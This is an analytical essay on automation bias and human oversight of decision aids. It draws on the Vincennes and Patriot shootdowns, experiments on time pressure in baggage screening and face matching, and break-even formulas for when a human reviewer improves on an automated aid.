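In 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings on the Vincennes blamed the operators. That was right in the sense that people misidentified the aircraft, reported a climb as a descent and didn't check the report. "Human error" fits the Patriot crew much less well, because they followed their rules and their display was wrong. People had mostly made their mistakes earlier and elsewhere, when they set the computer's criteria, planned the aircraft's route and prepared the crew. Ivor Caplin, the British minister who announced the Patriot findings, said no single cause was to blame.

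"Automation bias" is a poor description of the Vincennes case, where more attention to the machine's data would have helped. The term fits the outcome in Kuwait, which was a commission error, but it is less clear whether it fits the crew's reasoning. Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition would probably exclude the crew, because they had about a minute and almost no independent evidence. The term fits their commanders' decisions better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Patriot with Aegis and argues that an organisation's training and procedures can build the bias in.

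Ding argues that the way the US military buys software explains both accidents better than a focus on operators does. Contractors typically fixed the requirements first and let operators test the product only near the end, when changes were difficult and expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had used similar systems in Vietnam, argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The finished system didn't have one, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, sometimes in their heads. After the shoot-down, Crowe recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

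The tapes also show trouble with the controls. As the ship prepared to fire, one officer kept pressing the wrong buttons when the system prompted him to select a weapon. Meanwhile, another operator pressed the same request button more than 20 times without success. Stress and inexperience probably contributed, but designers should expect both in battle.

The case for blaming design is even stronger for the Patriot. Testing had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the fault or included it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board said that training exercises had also shown that encrypted IFF performed poorly.

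Design explains the Vincennes shootdown less completely. A better screen might have shown the crew within seconds that the aircraft wasn't descending, but it wouldn't have stopped them from expecting an F-14, and the correct altitude was already on the adviser's console. Ding also describes this way of buying software as typical of the US military, so it can't by itself explain why these systems had accidents when others built the same way did not.

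### What two disasters can't show

These cases were recorded because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often crews make such mistakes. In the main account of the war, Patriots fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. (Ding's figure of 25% includes an American jet's attack on a Patriot battery.) Across 41,000 sorties, the same two errors come to about one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how often crews followed a false alarm, because that requires a count of the false alarms they ignored. The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board give no such count in their published summaries.

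Successes also depended on crews trusting the system. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that waited for more evidence might have saved the Tornado but also let a missile through. Investigating one mistaken shot isn't enough to compare those risks.

We also can't isolate the effect of time pressure from these accidents. Besides having little time, the Vincennes crew faced gunfire, a violently turning ship, recent warnings and an inexperienced officer in an important position. The closest comparison is the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, which tracked the same airliner at the same time. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew thought it was a commercial flight. But the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards it, so we can't infer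 from its captain's judgement how the Vincennes crew would have done with more time or less stress.

Investigators also know the outcome before they start, which can make a warning look clearer than it was. Ding cites a government audit of Aegis testing that avoids this problem because it relied on interviews from before the shoot-down. The auditors found that crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of the next test attack. But an inquiry can still be too narrow. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis.

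Someone who studied only the Vincennes might conclude that crews should rely more on the machine's data. After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Each lesson fits the accident it came from, but choosing between them requires knowing how often people and machines are right as well as wrong. Experiments, including recent ones with soldiers, can measure this.

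## Do people follow automated advice more when they are hurried?

Hurried people often follow an automated aid more than people with time to spare do, but the effect is modest and doesn't appear in every experiment. Part of the effect arises because people make more mistakes when they hurry, so a good aid has more to correct, even if they trust it no more than usual. The evidence comes mostly from students and online volunteers with no professional training in the task and very little at stake.

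### Early results from a target-spotting task

In 2009 Rice and Keller reported that a deadline could make people work better with an aid. According to the summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and they did as well as the aid or better. Where they did better, they must have caught some of its errors.

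Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied both the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, and those in a hurry depended more on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable. Hurried people are worse at spotting targets anyway, so following bad advice probably didn't cause all of that harm.

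People who comply with an aid when hurried can keep complying when they have more time. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task*, a 2010 follow-up, tested 72 students in two sessions, each either hurried or not, with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who were hurried in the first session did just as well in the second, whether or not they were still hurried. They also kept complying when they had enough time to overrule the aid. If they had complied only because they couldn't check, they should have gone back to checking. Apparently they had learned that following the aid worked well, which was true of this aid but would be a bad lesson to apply to a less accurate one.

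Tunstall and Rice found that hurry helped less when the targets were easy to find. That makes sense, because people who can see the target for themselves lose less by ignoring the aid.

### Advice before or after looking

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, later looked for the same benefit in baggage screening and did not find it. They gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the bag, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the aid gave its advice after the inspection but before the final decision, and time pressure harmed the performance only of people working alone.

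Later papers describe this work in conflicting ways. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, say that time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, and cite this as a sign of over-reliance. Hua and colleagues describe a luggage study in which time pressure harmed performance only when people had no aid. Each description fits one of the two experiments.

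Neither experiment is good evidence that haste causes over-reliance. Salatino and colleagues note that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, but this would support that claim only if they agreed with more of them at 4.5 seconds than at 9. Over-reliance also doesn't explain the overall results well, because people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have matched it. Rieger and Manzey drew a narrower conclusion, that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

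The second experiment suggests that the advice helped people more when they were hurried. If their own inspections were worse at 4.5 seconds, as they were for people without an aid, the advice must have made up the difference. But that could be because they made more mistakes for the advice to correct, even if they were no more willing to change their minds.

Rieger and colleagues then tested 45 novices with the false-alarm-prone baggage aid described earlier, which was right on 85% of bags. Each participant had either 5 or 10 seconds per bag and worked with the aid for half of the experiment. The full X-ray appeared for 0.2 seconds. Participants then had to uncover it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much each person searched.

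People with 10 seconds were right on 90.4% of bags, and people with 5 seconds on 83.7%. The researchers found no evidence that hurried people depended more on the aid. They point out that earlier experiments used much tighter time limits. They also note that their participants had little reason to depend on the aid, because on average people were right more often without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%).

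That second explanation works better for the unhurried group. On the sensitivity measure d<sub>a</sub>, the aid scored 2.59, unhurried people 2.81 and hurried people 1.96. The hurried group could therefore have gained from relying on the aid more. They may not have realised this, since they saw only an overall score after every 60 bags. Or they may have relied on it slightly more, and an experiment with 45 people split into two groups was too small to detect the difference.

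Most of the harm from hurry came from missed threats. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a threat and by 4.0 points on bags without one. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hurried people wanted more evidence before reporting a threat. But they counted a missed deadline as "no threat", so some of the extra misses may have come from people running out of time.

A better aid seems to protect people from the effects of hurry. Rieger and Manzey (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. They applied the time pressure image by image in one experiment and block by block in the other. In both, hurry reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with the aid. People with the aid still did worse than the aid alone, however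 much time they had.

### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment is more detailed because it recorded answers before and after the advice. The 129 participants, all online volunteers in the United States, saw 78 pairs of photographs and judged whether each pair showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants then gave a first answer, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They could take as long as they liked to respond, so the only time pressure came from the short viewing time.

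The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants were told this in the instructions. It was based on a real neural network that had classified every pair correctly. To create errors, the researchers reversed the network's answer on six pairs with scores close to its threshold, two for each viewing time. For each viewing time, the aid therefore labelled one matching pair as different and one non-matching pair as the same.

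The first-answer figures in this table follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Improvement | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

People switched answers more often and gained more from the aid when they saw the faces for 2 seconds rather than 10, and both differences were statistically reliable. The advice also reduced the disadvantage of brief viewing, from about 5 percentage points in the first answers to about 2 in the final ones.

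Hua and colleagues expected hurried people to accept more of the aid's errors too. When the aid was wrong, some people abandoned a correct first answer after seeing the aid's, so accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The pattern looks roughly as predicted, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

This is weak evidence that haste has no such effect. Each person saw only two of the aid's errors at each viewing time, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Adding more errors would have made the aid less accurate than modern face recognition, and people might have treated it differently. A much longer experiment could include more errors while keeping the aid as accurate.

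The increase in switching is less certain than it looks in the table, because this was the researchers' second attempt. Their first experiment, which used different faces, had a large sample and was preregistered (they recorded their plans in advance). Its results were in the same direction, but none of the effects were statistically significant. People's first answers had been unexpectedly accurate, which left the aid little to improve, so the researchers chose a harder test. That was reasonable, and they reported it openly. Still, the effect may be small or absent when people can do the task fairly well by themselves.

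### More disagreement or less resistance?

Hurried people might switch to an aid's answer more often for two reasons. They make more mistakes, so they disagree with a good aid more often and have more chances to switch. They may also be more likely to switch when they disagree, and only this would be a change in how they treat advice.

The switching rate can rise just because people disagree with the aid more often. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of bags. A screener is right on 80% of bags when she has plenty of time and 60% when she is hurried, whether or not the aid is right. Hurried or not, she gives way in half of her disagreements with the aid.

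| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements when the aid is right | 18 | 36 |
| Disagreements when the aid is wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Answers switched | 13 | 21 |
| Correct answers switched to wrong ones | 4 | 3 |
| Aid's errors that remain in her final answers | 6 | 7 |

She switches her answer on 21 bags instead of 13, although she is no more willing to switch when the aid disagrees with her. Negative consultations fall from four to three because she has fewer correct answers to abandon. But her final answers include one more of the aid's errors, because she more often makes the same mistake before seeing the advice. Counting only changed answers would miss this kind of error.

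If hurry also made her give way in two thirds of her disagreements, she would switch her answer on 28 bags. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to know the share of disagreements in which people give way, as well as the total number of switches.

Hua and colleagues acknowledge that less accurate first answers gave people more opportunities to switch. On average, first answers were wrong on 37.2% of pairs at 2 seconds and 32.4% at 10 seconds. Because the aid was nearly always right, people disagreed with it at close to these rates. As a rough estimate, dividing the paper's average switching rates by these figures suggests that people switched in about 48% of disagreements at 2 seconds and 46% at 10 seconds. Allowing for the aid's errors changes the estimates to about 49% and 45%.

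By these estimates, more disagreement accounts for half to three quarters of the extra switching. The remaining two to four percentage points may reflect a greater willingness to follow the advice, but could also be due to chance.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) directly measured how people respond when an AI system disagrees with them. They asked 302 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Haduong and Smith chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. In the hurried condition, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

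Haduong and Smith found that hurried people followed good advice less and bad advice more when the advice came with an explanation. They corrected wrong answers less often after good advice, and kept correct answers less often after bad advice. These drops were statistically significant when ChatGPT had written the explanation. If hurry simply made people more willing to give way, they should have corrected wrong answers more often after good advice.

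*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to advice, counting it as a hit when someone follows correct advice and a false alarm when they follow incorrect advice. This separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, hurry seems to have reduced that ability more than it increased readiness.

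ChatGPT's explanations may be partly responsible. It justified whatever label the researchers gave it, right or wrong, and hurried readers had less time to notice a weak justification. The result may therefore not apply to an aid that shows only a label. When the researchers analysed all the conditions together, they found that pressure, which included financial penalties as well as deadlines, made people less likely to keep a correct answer after bad advice but had no clear effect on how often they used good advice.

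Other evidence that haste makes people accept more bad advice is mixed. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that time pressure only marginally increased over-reliance when people solving logic puzzles saw the advice after giving a first answer. Tatasciore and Loft found a clearer effect in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions, and they used it less accurately with 12 seconds per decision than with 25. According to Salatino and colleagues, the hurried participants also detected fewer of the automation's errors. However, people can miss an error because they haven't had time to find it, without having formed an opinion of their own to give up.

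### Why might hurried people give way?

One possible reason is that hurried people search less and so have less evidence to set against the advice. In Rieger and colleagues' baggage experiment, people uncovered more of the image when it contained no threat, because they couldn't stop early by finding one. Time pressure reduced this extra searching from 22.7% of the image to 16.8%, and the aid reduced it from 22.0% to 18.0%. In the letter-search experiments, Rieger and Manzey found that people searched less under time pressure and less with an aid, and concluded that people were following the aid without checking thoroughly.

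But people who search less don't always follow an aid more. The hurried baggage screeners searched less but showed no sign of depending more on the aid. Hurry evidently did make them rely more on what they had learned for themselves about where threats usually appeared. Most threats were in the same quarter of the image, and hurried screeners were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when a threat was there than when it was elsewhere. Location made no difference to the accuracy of unhurried screeners.

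Lower confidence is another possible reason. Hua and colleagues asked participants whether each answer was a guess, probably right or definitely right. When the aid was correct, people switched to its answer on 30% of pairs after a guess and on 6.7% after a "definitely right" answer. Both percentages include pairs on which the person and the aid already agreed, so they are not acceptance rates. Guesses were also wrong more often, so they conflicted with the aid more often.

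Confidence still matters after allowing for this. Judging by the published counts, people who disagreed with a correct aid switched to its answer roughly two thirds of the time when their first answer was a guess, and less than a third of the time when it was a "definitely". It is less clear whether hurry makes people follow advice more by lowering their confidence. Hua and colleagues found fairly similar confidence at all three viewing times. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists followed AI advice somewhat more under a countdown, although their average confidence hardly changed.

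If the advice comes first, it may create a starting-point bias, so that a person who has just seen "threat" needs less evidence to give that answer. This bias would matter more in a hurry, as the careful and hurried screeners from the earlier example show. Suppose advice moves each screener's starting point towards the recommended answer by a tenth of the distance between her boundaries.

| | Errors after correct advice | Errors with no advice | Errors after wrong advice |
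|---|---|---|---|
| Careful screener | 0.8% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Hurried screener | 19% | 27% | 36% |

Getting bad advice instead of good raises the careful screener's error rate by about 3 percentage points and the hurried screener's by 17. Both give the advice the same weight relative to their decision boundaries, so the hurried screener can follow it more often even if they trust it no more than the careful screener does.

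A master's thesis from Utrecht University offers some tentative evidence that people follow automated advice more when they are hurried. In *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Some people had a human adviser and others an AI one. Van Rossum fitted an evidence accumulation model to their choices and response times. The advice mainly appeared to shift the model's starting point, meaning that people leaned towards the advised answer before they began weighing the evidence. This lean was stronger under time pressure and when the advice was more accurate.

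With enough time, people tended to go against advice from the AI that was right 60% of the time. Time pressure weakened this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time. With human advisers, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was good. Going against advice that is right more often than not is a mistake, so hurry may have partly corrected one bias. The study had only 74 participants, and each saw only one type of adviser, so these subtle differences need to be replicated.

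Rieger and Manzey's baggage experiments also don't fit the starting-point account well. If early advice influences hurried people more strongly, a highly reliable aid should have protected them best when it gave its advice before they saw the bag. But it protected them only when the advice came afterwards. Perhaps people gave little weight to a recommendation they saw first, or let their own hurried inspection override it.

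When people see the advice after giving a first answer, it can be sensible for them to switch to the aid's answer more readily if they are hurried. An aid that is right 92.3% of the time is right 12 times for every error. In the example above, the hurried screener working alone is right 73% of the time, or fewer than 3 times for every error, while the careful one is right about 55 times for every error. If their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the hurried screener should accept the aid's answer when they disagree, and the careful one should keep their own.

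By this standard, the people in Hua and colleagues' experiment deferred to the aid too little at every viewing time. Even the "definitely" answers they gave before seeing the advice were right only 73.9% of the time, so the aid was usually more likely to be right than they were.

### Which part of the decision is hurried?

A reviewer needs time to inspect the case and then time to reconsider after seeing the advice. Hurrying these two stages could have opposite effects on how much reviewers follow the advice. Their own answers get worse when they have less time to inspect, which leaves more errors for the advice to correct. But they may just keep those answers if they have less time to reconsider.

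Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had more time to make the final decision. The effect of the time they had to look at the problem beforehand depended on the task. People also tended to stick with their first answers, which fits the earlier findings that hurried people repeat their previous choices and leave defaults in place.

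Hua and colleagues hurried people only during the inspection and gave them unlimited time to reconsider. That setup is good for detecting an increase in switching, but a passport officer has to inspect and reconsider within the same short time. Some passport controls aim to process each passenger in 40 to 70 seconds. An officer who spends most of that time comparing the faces may have a better first answer but too little time to think about why the software disagrees.

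## When does a human check improve on the aid alone?

A reviewer can improve on an aid only by overruling it when it is wrong, and makes the result worse by overruling it when it is right. A good aid is usually right, so the reviewer has far more chances to do harm than to help. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, the people who made the final decision were right on 78.9% of pairs, compared with 92.3% for the aid alone.

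### The break-even point

Suppose an aid for yes-or-no decisions is right with probability A. A reviewer overturns a share o of its correct answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones. Then:

Final accuracy = A(1 − o) + (1 − A)c

Without the reviewer, accuracy would be A. The review loses A × o and gains (1 − A) × c, so it helps only if:

c / o > A / (1 − A)

For an aid that is right 92.3% of the time, the ratio on the right is 12. This aid makes 77 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches half of them gains about 38 correct answers, but loses as many by overturning 4.2% of the 923 that were already correct. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would cancel the gain by overturning only 0.5% of the correct answers.

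Hua and colleagues' participants fell far short of this standard. Their final accuracy was 78.9%, so even if they caught none of the aid's errors, they must have overturned 14.5% of its correct answers. If they caught every error, they must have overturned 23% of the correct answers, and the ratio of the share of errors caught to the share of correct answers overturned was only 4.4.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an aid's answer and then made a final decision. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts for five of those studies.

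| Task | Aid alone | Correct answers overturned | Errors caught | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 80% | 20% | 66% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 17% | 29% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 81% | 10% | 39% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 10% | 63% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 5.5% | 42% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

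The radiologists who read the knee scans caught two thirds of the aid's errors but still made the results worse than the aid alone. The endoscopists who looked for colorectal lesions caught a smaller share, but they improved on their aid by 7 percentage points because they seldom overturned a correct answer. Their aid was also weaker, and so easier to improve on.

Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the failures came from clinicians overruling an aid that was more accurate than they were, rather than deferring to it too much. The paper instead describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong aid discourages people from correcting it. But in the knee study, radiologists stuck to a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times, and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice only 21 times. The other failures show the same pattern.

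### How sure should a reviewer be?

The break-even formula judges a reviewer over many cases, but a reviewer also needs a rule for the case in front of them. When a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the person was right with probability q before seeing the advice, then:

Odds that the person is right = [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [A / (1 − A)]

When a reviewer disagrees with the aid, the odds that the reviewer is right are even if q equals A. A reviewer should therefore overrule this aid only when they are more than 92.3% sure, and only if they are in fact right more than 92.3% of the time when they feel that sure. Someone who is 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1 in favour from their own judgement and 12 to 1 against from the aid's. Together these give odds of 9 to 12, or a 43% chance of being right.

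Few people in the face-matching study had such good grounds for overruling the aid. Even their "definitely" answers were right only 73.9% of the time, so by the formula, a person who kept such an answer when the aid disagreed would be right about one time in five.

The rule assumes both answers are equally likely beforehand. When threats are rare, a screener needs much less evidence to dismiss an alarm than to overrule an all-clear.

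It also assumes that the aid gives only a verdict, without a score showing how close the decision was. If participants in the face-matching study had seen the scores, they could have trusted the aid less on pairs near its threshold, where it made all its errors, and more on the rest.

### When people and aids make the same mistakes

The rule also assumes that the person's errors and the aid's errors are independent, so that the aid is right equally often whether the person is right or wrong. The errors usually aren't independent, because some cases are hard for both.

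Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this overlap on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts and spotting deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet, a language model, on 65.3%. The panels were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with the 62.5% expected if their errors had been independent of Sonnet's. They could therefore have corrected Sonnet on at most 12.7% of all questions, instead of about 22%.

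When a reviewer and an aid make the same errors, the reviewer can catch fewer of the aid's mistakes. Shared errors also strengthen the case for siding with the more accurate of the two when they disagree, such as an aid that is right on 90 of 100 cases over a reviewer who is right on 80.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Only the reviewer right | 8 | 4 |
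| Only the aid right | 18 | 14 |
| Odds in favour of the aid when they disagree | 2.25 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

In both columns, the cases that only the aid gets right outnumber those that only the reviewer gets right by ten, because that is the difference in their overall accuracy. This difference doesn't depend on how much their errors overlap, so we can test the face-matching result without assuming independence. On the pairs where people answered "definitely", the aid was right 93.5% of the time and the people 73.9%, so they would have done better to defer to the aid even on these pairs.

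Advice can itself increase the overlap between people's errors and the aid's. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, the panels were right on only 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong by itself, down from 36.7%. They did 7.3 percentage points better on the questions it had got right. Overall accuracy barely changed, so that figure alone would not reveal the loss of useful corrections. The comparison wasn't controlled, however, and other differences between the groups may explain some of the change.

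Agreement between a person and an aid is also less informative when their evidence overlaps. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse cases where people treat an aid's advice as independent of their own evidence, although both rest partly on the same facts. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor has evidence that is 50 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. The probability of illness is then about 5%. If an aid reports equally strong evidence from a separate source, the probability rises to 71%. If the doctor and the aid have both read the same blood test, it stays at 5%, and a doctor who counts the test twice may treat a healthy patient. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were at risk of a similar mistake when they repeated an identification check that the computer had already taken into account.

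In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of expert trivia players answered questions, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. With the suggestions, the teams did better than either the people or the AI systems alone. But when one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

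### Why haste cuts both ways

*Beyond AI advice*, the study that applied signal detection theory to advice, contains a formula that helps to explain what haste does to a reviewer. It assumes that people keep their answer when the aid agrees with it, and that their own errors are independent of the aid's. In that case, with p as the reviewer's accuracy before seeing the advice, the break-even condition becomes:

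[p / (1 − p)] × [share of wrong advice resisted / share of correct advice resisted] > A / (1 − A)

Both shares refer to cases where the reviewer and the aid disagree. The first factor measures how good the reviewer is at the task, and the second measures how well they tell bad advice from good. If the reviewer resists both kinds of advice equally often, the second factor is 1, and they can improve on the aid only by being more accurate than the aid.

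Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people resisted 80% of wrong advice but also 66% of correct advice, which makes the second factor only 1.2. At that value, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time alone can improve on an aid only if the aid is right less than about 83% of the time. If haste lowers the reviewer's own accuracy to 70%, this limit falls to 74%, and it falls further if haste also makes them worse at recognising bad advice.

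A hurried reviewer therefore has more reason to defer to a good aid, but one who always defers catches none of its errors and so adds nothing. In the face-matching experiment, the human check lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points when people saw the faces for ten seconds and by 14.7 points when they saw them for two seconds. With less time, people were also less accurate on the pairs the aid got wrong.

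### Evidence from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations.

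People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Reports that an aid "improves performance" are often based on the first comparison, which can't show whether the person adds anything to the aid.

People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combining them lowered performance on tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). It raised performance on tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance (g = 0.19). Whether the AI explained its answer or gave its confidence made no reliable difference.

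One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The break-even ratio was 2.7 in both tasks. To reach 90% accuracy, the people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits the formula above.

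Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the gap shrank to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work, but the pattern closely matches the earlier one in an almost entirely different set of studies.

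These averages combine experiments with very different results, and neither analysis separates hurried decisions from unhurried ones. The averages are strong evidence that a human check doesn't improve on a good aid by default, but much weaker evidence about any particular checkpoint or clinic.

In one exception, reported by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, people came close to the best possible use of an aid when they identified everyday objects in distorted pictures. The researchers think this was probably because people are experts at recognising such objects, had to state their confidence, and learned the right answer after every picture. Even there, people clearly outperformed the aid only when it was the weakest of the three versions tested.

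### Combining independent judgements

If people judge advice poorly, one solution is to have them decide without seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary review with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

Suppose that each person is right with probability p and everyone's errors are independent. The procedure corrects the AI only when both people are right, and overturns a correct answer only when both are wrong. So c is p² and o is (1 − p)², and the procedure improves on the AI if:

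[p / (1 − p)]² > A / (1 − A)

To improve on an aid that is right 92.3% of the time, each person has to be right only about 78% of the time. A single person who couldn't tell good advice from bad would need to be right more than 92.3% of the time.

The procedure beat ordinary review in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. In disagreements where the AI was right, reviewers adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently chose it 71% of the time. But in disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for reviewers, because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. The published averages imply that these gains and losses almost cancelled out, leaving the procedure about as accurate as the AI alone. The independence assumption also makes the procedure look more accurate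 than it is.

The procedure also takes time. The second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which may be practical for a pathology department but not for a missile crew. It can fail when people are barely better than chance, as they were with fake hotel reviews.

Larger groups can do better. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made different errors.

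### Dividing the cases

Another option is to let the aid decide the cases it handles well and give a person the rest. The change in accuracy is:

Gain = share of cases given to people × (people's accuracy on them − aid's accuracy on them)

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared people with an AI at checking 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5% and people on 71.3%. Having people judge those sentences instead raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they were shown search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict.

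This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they reported results for, so the gain may be slightly overstated. Dividing the cases also meant that people had to check only 15% of the sentences, so a team with a fixed number of hours could spend almost seven times as long on each, an advantage the accuracy figures don't reflect.

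Later attempts were less successful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, they did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than if they had used the better source for every case. A perfect rule would have gained more than ten points, so the difficulty was in choosing which cases to hand over.

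### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search. If catching an error is worth k times as much as overturning a correct answer costs, the break-even condition becomes:

c / o > A / [k(1 − A)]

Suppose a missed threat does as much harm as ten needless searches, and a screener rechecks only the bags that an aid has cleared. If 92.3% of those decisions are correct, she improves on the aid when the share of its errors she corrects is more than 1.2 times the share of its correct decisions she overturns. That ratio would have to exceed 12 if both kinds of error were equally harmful. If she catches half the missed threats, she can search up to 42% of the harmless bags and still do more good than harm. If she instead rechecks only alarms, and 92.3% of those are correct, the ratio must exceed 120, because her errors let threats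 through while her successes only save searches. The same hurried screener could therefore improve results when rechecking cleared bags but worsen them when rechecking alarms.

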